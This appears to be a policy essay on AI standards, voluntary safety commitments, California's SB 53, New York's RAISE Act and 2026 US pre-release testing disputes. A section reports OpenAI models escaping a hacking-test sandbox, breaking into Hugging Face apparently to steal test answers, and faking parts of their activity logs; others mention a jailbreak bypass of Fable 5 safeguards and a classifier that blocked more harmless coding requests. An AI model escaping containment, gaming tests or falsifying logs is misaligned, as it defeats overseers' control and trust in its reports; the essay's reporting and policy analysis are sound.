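Work on a standard begins when a member proposes it and enough countries vote to start and promise experts. The experts write a draft in a working group, and the committee comments on it, often more than once. The draft goes to the national members for a formal vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If only the 39 participating countries voted and none abstained, ten objections would be enough to block it. A further vote may follow if the text changes. The process usually takes about three years.

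Before the formal vote, the committee looks for consensus, which for ISO means that no important group still objects strongly to a substantial point. If countries disagree about a number, such as an acceptable error rate, the easiest way to end the argument is often to remove the number and require each organisation to set its own, which makes compliance harder to check.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a good example of what this process can achieve. It sets requirements for an AI *management system*, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and procedures for correcting mistakes. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation has such a system and follows it, which helps customers who want to know whether anyone at a supplier is in charge of AI risk.

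The certificate does not show that any particular model is safe. CAISI and UK AISI try to get past a model's safeguards and measure its hacking ability, but the auditor does neither. A certified developer could still release a model that helps people attack computer networks, if the developer had assessed and accepted the risk under its own procedures. Many customers may not realise this, partly because they usually have to pay to read what a certificate covers, as ISO and IEC fund themselves by selling their standards.

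### Zero drafts and standards for agents

NIST is trying to speed up the early part of this process by writing "zero drafts", complete first versions of standards that it prepares with public input and then offers to a standards body. It announced the pilot in March 2025, hoping also to involve people who would never join a standards committee. NIST proposed four topics, and Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* reports that two went ahead: testing AI systems, and documenting models and datasets for the public.

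The first full draft, on documentation, appeared in July 2026, sixteen months after the announcement, and contains templates that developers could fill in. NIST took comments until 16 September and said the next revision might be the last. NIST will then submit the text to a standards body as a proposal, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private organisation that represents the United States at ISO.

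A good first draft could save a committee months of writing, but the committee can still rewrite it, and voting takes just as long. NIST has a second motive for the pilot, which it presents as a way to carry out an instruction in the AI Action Plan to use America's position in standards bodies to promote approaches that favour innovation. Whoever writes the first draft has a lot of influence over the final text, because other countries then have to argue for changes.

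In February 2026 CAISI launched a standards initiative to make AI agents secure and able to work with one another. That April, NIST (2026) described work on agents that includes finding ways to identify them and control what they may access, taking part in American and international standards work, and researching how to measure agents. A request for information on agent security drew about 400 replies.

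Interoperability is easier to standardize than security, because everyone gains from using the same protocol. CAISI built a system that keeps modifying its attacks until they succeed, and CAISI found that ordinary security benchmarks often overstate how well models resist an attacker who adapts. A standard that listed particular attacks would therefore go out of date quickly. One that only required "testing against adaptive attackers" would last longer, but a company could meet it with weak tests.

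### Three ways for institutes to take part

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* set out three ways for the institutes to play a larger part. The first would bring together the institutes of the countries and blocs that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in May 2024, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU. The second would add China, or consist of the United States and China alone. In the third, the institutes would work as advisers within SC 42. The paper judged each option on its responsiveness (how well it could keep up with AI), its legitimacy (which depends on broad participation and trust) and its technical expertise.

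| Model | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for the most capable models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Globally inclusive (SC 42) | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

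The paper recommended pursuing all three models, with the institutes keeping the work consistent. The Seoul group could write standards quickly and later submit them to SC 42. According to the paper, the third model would be the easiest to set up because the committee already exists, whereas most institutes would need wider mandates and more staff for the first.

This division of labour is sensible, but it gives the most contentious job, setting safety thresholds, to the group with the least legitimacy. It also leaves a practical gap, because Chinese companies such as Z.ai publish some of the models that worry the institutes most and would have little reason to accept thresholds that China had no part in setting.

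Since 2024 the institutes have moved closest to the first model. Their international network includes Kenya and every Seoul signatory except Germany and Italy. NIST says the network's preliminary consensus on automated testing reflects much of CAISI's work, including AI 800-2. The network has agreed on how to run and report tests, but not on the safety thresholds the paper discussed.

The third model continues through SC 42, and will also continue through NIST's zero drafts if a standards body accepts them. The second model looks least likely because NIST gives its centre the task of helping to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. That goal would make it hard to negotiate a joint safety baseline with China.

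### How flexible the route is

People often prefer voluntary standards to legislation because they are easier to change. The record so far is mixed:

| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Network meeting to preliminary consensus | December 2025 to February 2026 | About 2 months |
| Public comments on AI 800-2 | 30 January to 31 March 2026 | 60 days |
| Incident workshop to report | 14 May to 2 November 2026 | Over 5 months |
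| Last monitoring workshop to report | May 2025 to March 2026 | About 10 months |
| Order to revise the risk framework | July 2025, unfinished in June 2026 | At least 10 months |
| Announcement of zero drafts to first full draft | March 2025 to July 2026 | 16 months |
| Usual interval before ISO revises a standard | – | 5 years |

Small groups of specialists can agree on testing methods within months. Turning comments into a final text takes longer, and the international committees are slower still. SC 42 may reopen a standard at any time, so the five-year interval between reviews is mostly customary, but each revision has to go through the committee again. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and then, 59 days later, GLM-5.3, so a model can be superseded during a single public comment period.

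Voluntary guidance is also flexible because a company can legally ignore outdated recommendations. A tester who finds a better method than the one in AI 800-2 can use it immediately. But a company can also ignore current guidance that it finds inconvenient.

Speed is also a poor measure of success if nobody can tell whether the resulting standard works. GovCIO's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* describes a 2026 report for NIST, which found that AI standards often lack clear metrics. The report proposes spelling out the steps by which a standard is supposed to achieve its goals, such as reducing harm, so that researchers can check whether it does. The report only sketches this approach. Good evidence on the effects of AI standards will probably take years to collect.

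Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD, complained at a 2026 conference that standards describe what good looks like but "don't tell you how to measure good". This is a fair criticism of the risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001. CAISI's guidance on evaluations explains how to measure a model but not what result would be good enough. A company could follow all of these documents and still have to decide for itself whether its model was safe to release.

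## Whether companies keep voluntary commitments, and laws that hold them to them

Since 2023, governments have asked AI developers to state publicly what they will do, which lets outsiders hold them to it. In 2025, California passed a law that can penalise large developers for breaking rules they wrote for themselves.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies agreed to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks with governments and one another, to guard model weights against theft, and to reward people who reported flaws. The other four commitments covered watermarks for AI-generated images and sound, public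 reports on what models can do, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change.

The first version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Read literally, it did not cover a new model slightly weaker than the best of these. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best. Both versions were meant to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

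The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments secured at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, went further. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts twenty signatories, including three from China. Each company agreed to set its own thresholds for "intolerable" risk and to publish them in a safety framework, along with what it would do if a model reached them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

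### How far they kept the promises

The most thorough check on the White House commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company gives access to model weights only to staff who need it. They then searched documents that the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers answered each question separately for each company. They agreed 76% of the time and settled their disagreements with their co-authors.

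The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed last, scored lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged about 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scores of zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one place, but its results for individual companies fit the lower figure.) They did best on watermarking, averaging 92%, but that figure is inflated because companies that made no images or sound passed automatically. The eight that did averaged 84%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing private information with the government, through their testing agreements with the American institute.

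A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments, because only one of the eight was to publish anything. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero on security. Some scores may also be too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

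It is also unclear how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but presumably would have done so anyway to sell the models. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. I expect the White House invited the most safety-conscious large developers first, which would also produce this gap.

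The easiest Seoul commitment to check is the promise to publish a framework. By late 2025 eight of the twenty signatories had not done so, including all three Chinese companies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and assign responsibility for them. Scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. The frameworks' vague wording seems a bigger problem, because it often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept a commitment.

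Companies can also rewrite their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out its safety rules, to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, would announce any adjustment, and would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. A reasonable argument for this is that holding back one model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But the clause makes OpenAI's safety rules depend partly on its least careful competitor, and if every developer adopted it, one reckless release could lead them all to loosen their rules.

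The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that by July 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, like OpenAI, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported the finding.

### Why companies comply, and when they stop

A company may keep a promise because its staff believe in it, or for commercial reasons such as protecting its reputation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in autumn 2026 that it was in the company's self-interest for people to feel that it was building AI safely. Concern for reputation encourages a company to keep its promises only to the extent that outsiders can tell whether it is keeping them, and for model-weight security they mostly can't.

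Business customers can demand evidence of safety before they buy, but they have much more reason to ask whether a model will leak their data than whether it could help a stranger make a biological weapon. Companies can be held liable for some of the harm to strangers, because a court may treat a broken safety promise as evidence of carelessness. An insurer that expects to pay for such cases may charge careless companies more. But insurers set prices from past claims, and there are few for AI catastrophes. A large enough disaster would also cost more than the company could pay, so neither it nor its insurer would cover the full loss.

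Companies may also hope that a promise will persuade legislators not to regulate them, though this motive is weak when no law seems likely to pass. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, leading developers agreed with the Trump administration on a new nonbinding framework that calls for more internal oversight and independent audits. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta circulated an early version before the chief executives met the president. Lehane said the companies would have to make the commitments more specific. Vagueness was also one of Wang and colleagues' main complaints about the 2023 commitments.

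Competition weakens all of these motives. Suppose that keeping a promise costs a company *c*, that breaking it and being found out would cost *L*, and that the chance of discovery is *p*. On commercial grounds alone, the company should keep the promise only if

c < p × L.

Competition raises *c*, because rivals can take customers while a company delays a release to run more tests. Vague wording lowers *p*. A law can raise *p* by forcing companies to disclose what they do, and raise *L* by adding a penalty. It also applies to competitors, which reduces the disadvantage of being careful. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), made this last argument, saying the bill would turn existing voluntary commitments into law and "establish a level playing field". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded Anthropic's support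 for the bill, while several technology industry groups opposed it or demanded changes.

### How SB 53 works

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. The first, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

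The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold is ten times the one at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Most of the duties fall on *large* frontier developers, meaning those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, was above $500 million in the previous year.

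The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using its models internally.

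When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It may remove trade secrets and security details from published documents, but must describe and justify what it removed. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

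Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027.

A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or report what the law requires, making a materially false statement, or breaking its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A false statement brings no penalty if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns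 internally.

Suppose a large developer's framework promises that, before release, outside experts will check whether each new model could help with biological weapons. No California law requires that check, but if the company skips it, the attorney general can sue the company for breaking its own framework. If the company then publishes a report saying the check took place, it has probably committed a second violation.

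The company could also delete the promise first. The law allows this if the company publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so the public might learn about the weaker rule only after the model's release.

The maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company that can face it. A company that earned an extra $20 million by skipping a test and releasing a model sooner would still profit after paying that penalty. It could lose much more, though, because a court might count several violations and a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must report incidents and avoid false statements.

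### The first serious test

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability. They found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the test environment to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

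An official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of the law's categories of reportable incidents require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. It applies only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

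KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. I think this is less clear than it sounds, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, and outside investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The attorney general could argue that the exclusion does not apply, but would still have to show the increase in catastrophic risk.

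The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to disclose them and let in investigators from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

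Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). This appears to be the furthest enforcement has gone. Bonta said developers were legally responsible for ensuring that their models did not carry out cyberattacks. SB 53 contains no such general duty, so a case about the attack itself might have to rely on other laws. But if OpenAI's published framework promised to contain its models during tests, Bonta could also ask whether OpenAI had complied with it.

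After the attack, OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Wiener believes SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have covered the attack. That is hard to verify, but mandatory audits would at least have given outside investigators access without needing OpenAI's permission.

### Whether a company can write itself an easy framework

The main objection to SB 53 is that it rewards companies for promising little. The law requires a developer to set danger thresholds but does not specify where. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise to run three specific tests than a promise of "appropriate testing", which lets it defend almost anything it does. Lawyers at a careful company may therefore advise it to replace precise commitments with vague ones, which could leave the public with less information than the voluntary system did. *California's AI Safety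 Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

Supporters reply that disclosure lets other people judge the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues could compare twelve companies' frameworks because the companies had published them. Customers can do the same, and legislators can take the best practice from one framework and require it of every company. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) similarly see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and say California still needs better outside assessment and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

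I find this reply convincing when a company omits something or openly backs away from a commitment. If a company drops a test that its competitors still run, people will notice, and the company must give a reason. The reply is much less convincing when the language is vague. Outsiders can give a vague framework a low score, as Stelling and colleagues did, but the attorney general can't penalise a company for breaking a promise it never clearly made. Requiring companies to state measurable thresholds, and having someone independent check them, would address much of the objection while still letting companies choose their methods.

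### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) started out quite different from SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December 2025 only if legislators amended it. Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. Its required frameworks and model reports are now identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The main differences are in reporting and supervision:

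| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Who enforces the law | Attorney general | A new office in that department, and the attorney general |
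| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The new office could be the most important difference. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that it can make rules. Depending on how far that power extends, New York may be able to ask for more precise frameworks without passing another law. Large developers must also file an ownership statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and pay a share of the department's costs, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. California's law gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable source of money. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

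### Legal protection for following NIST

Texas gives companies a reason to follow NIST's guidance without requiring them to. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a few intentional misuses, such as developing AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk-management framework.

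This makes voluntary guidance useful in court. But a company sets its own risk tolerance, so it could qualify for the defence while accepting risks that most people would reject. That matters less in Texas than it would elsewhere, because the law mainly targets deliberate misuse, and a company that sincerely follows the framework is unlikely to be building AI to encourage self-harm.

Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, applied the same idea to discrimination, a harder problem because it can easily happen without anyone intending it. The law required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent it. A company that found and corrected a violation could defend itself by showing that it followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. In 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

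### Britain's unfinished plan and the fight over state laws

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim that July in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans. Two years later, Britain still had no such law.

US states have passed AI laws while Congress has argued about whether to stop them. TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* described a 2025 Republican budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws. The order can't repeal those laws, but the federal government can challenge them in court or try to attach conditions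 to funding. New York Governor Hochul still signed the RAISE Act soon afterwards.

Later proposals would replace state rules with federal ones. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would block state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, large developers would instead have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

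A Senate draft in September would also override state laws, but it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Whether a federal override would weaken safety rules depends heavily on what replaces the state laws. SB 53 does not authorize blocking a model, so the Senate draft could be stricter than the law it displaced, but overriding state laws without replacing them would return companies to voluntary commitments.

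In December 2026 California legislators introduced bills, including proposals for independent oversight of frontier developers. The House draft could conflict with some of them, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), but nobody had yet formally introduced it in Congress.

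## Pre-release testing in the United States, voluntary in law and disputed in practice

The federal government has a plan for testing AI models before release, but companies are not legally required to take part. President Trump signed the plan as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to force two of Anthropic's models offline, and by the end of the month OpenAI had limited the release of its newest model at the government's request. People now disagree about whether a large developer could refuse in practice.

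### What the order asks for

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Because the definition depends on hacking ability, it would exclude a model that hacked poorly but could help someone make a biological weapon. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes, makes the determination, but the wording leaves unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model.

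Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer that joins can:

1. ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
3. work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release. The order does not limit how long the partners may have exclusive access to the model, so the public release could come much later than a month after testing starts.

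Letting some users go first makes sense because a bank or a power company can use a new model to find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals get the same model. The order also created a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can share newly found flaws and coordinate repairs.

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It creates no power to refuse a release, no penalty for declining to take part, and no rights that developers could enforce in court. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), participating developers have little ability to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and the order defines no standard.

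Trump had earlier declined to sign a very similar draft with a 90-day review, according to a critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The critic considered the final order a win for officials worried about safety, and thought it was a mistake because it would make licensing easier to introduce.

### CAISI's smaller part

The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of the work and does not mention CAISI. The three agencies must consult the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, about the overall design, but the order does not list NIST among the bodies that the NSA director consults about the designation. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI a significant choice.

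CAISI still has its own testing agreements with developers, and it tested Anthropic's safeguards during the June dispute. But officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI released an assessment of a Chinese model in September, so the pause was either temporary or limited to some models.

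In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI's staff were answering informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so it was never independent of the president in the way a court is. But White House offices had taken part in negotiating when a model could be released, and testers who report to the negotiators may find it harder to deliver an inconvenient result.

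### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and other testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

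Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around them. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on the evening of Friday 12 June requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

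David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

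Anthropic later tested other models and reported that all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government's case is harder to assess because, according to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

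Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that Commerce had treated as inadequate.

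In return, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, and supply computing power for the testers' research. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The exact terms of those commitments remain undisclosed.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

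OpenAI was preparing its own release, GPT-5.6, during the ban. It had been showing the model to the government for about a month and expected it might have to stagger the launch. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

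OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the model to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* uses milder wording, saying that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Approving a company's customers would give the government much more control than receiving a list of them.

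The company also objected publicly, saying it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default" because it kept useful tools from network defenders and others. It had agreed to the process because it thought this was the fastest way to a general release. In OpenAI's tests, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 had found flaws in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack without human help.

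A source confirmed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration gave OpenAI a "green light" for a general launch after further testing. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Axios described the government and the leading companies as negotiating access to powerful models case by case. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that the company made many changes during the talks. A test that leads a developer to improve its model is a success for a voluntary system, though outsiders cannot judge the changes without knowing what the officials wanted.

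### A framework that only participants may read

OpenAI had hoped that the executive order would produce a repeatable process. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete, but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went over it with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that they planned to give details only to participants.

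Smaller developers complained, because a company that has read the rules can plan its tests and launch date around them, while a competitor that hasn't must guess. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fears that the government was quietly deciding who got a head start. In September a coalition from the left and the right asked for the rules to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Those developers especially need to know the rules, because they cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights.

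Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies for the records (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon handed over 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) was surprised by the speed but thought the pages revealed very little. In early November the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government does not appear to have published a public version of the framework by early December.

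Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to do badly on a published hacking test, and the tasks themselves might help attackers. But the government could keep the tasks secret and still publish the procedure: who has to be told what, how long each stage lasts, and what happens when a model crosses the threshold. CAISI does something similar with PortBench, keeping the tasks secret but publishing the scores.

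### Whether this amounts to licensing

The administration says participation is voluntary. The text of the order supports this, and OpenAI broke no law by planning an open launch. Some people also see the order as a fairly cautious response to a real danger. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes it as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with its recognition that it could not ignore serious national security risks.

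Critics with very different politics call the result licensing in practice, as does Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that another administration might also have acted against Anthropic's models, but warns that a president could use secret powers to favour friends, for example by naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that outsiders will not learn the criteria, the partners or the reasoning behind any decision. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a "kill-switch" to use whenever someone reports a flaw.

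An ordinary licence, such as one to sell a medicine or run a bank, comes with certain features that make the claim easier to test:

| Usual feature of a licence | Testing under the executive order | Export controls on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority to refuse | None | Claimed under export law, but doubtful |
| Published criteria | None; the benchmark is classified | None for imposing or reimposing them |
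| Deadline for a decision | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model; none for public release | None; the controls lasted 18 days |
| Reasons | Officials share assessments "as appropriate" | No specific details in the letter, according to Anthropic |
| Appeal | No enforceable rights | None offered when Commerce lifted the controls |

The testing scheme is not a licensing system in law, because the government cannot refuse a release under it. The export controls come closer, since Commerce required a licence, but they covered only two models from one company. "Licensing" may overstate what the two amount to together, because a drug company that applies for a licence knows what it must prove and can challenge a refusal.

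The export controls also had a weak legal basis. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. Just Security, a law and policy publication, notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. But Fable 5's users receive only answers to the questions they send over the internet, not the model itself.

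Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to treat that exchange as an export. Commerce's past rules require the "release" of a technology, and the department explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as release. Commerce also cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but its letter covered all foreign nationals.

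Commerce could reply that access to a model is nearly as good as having the model, because foreign companies can copy much of its ability by training on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned about distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that people can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

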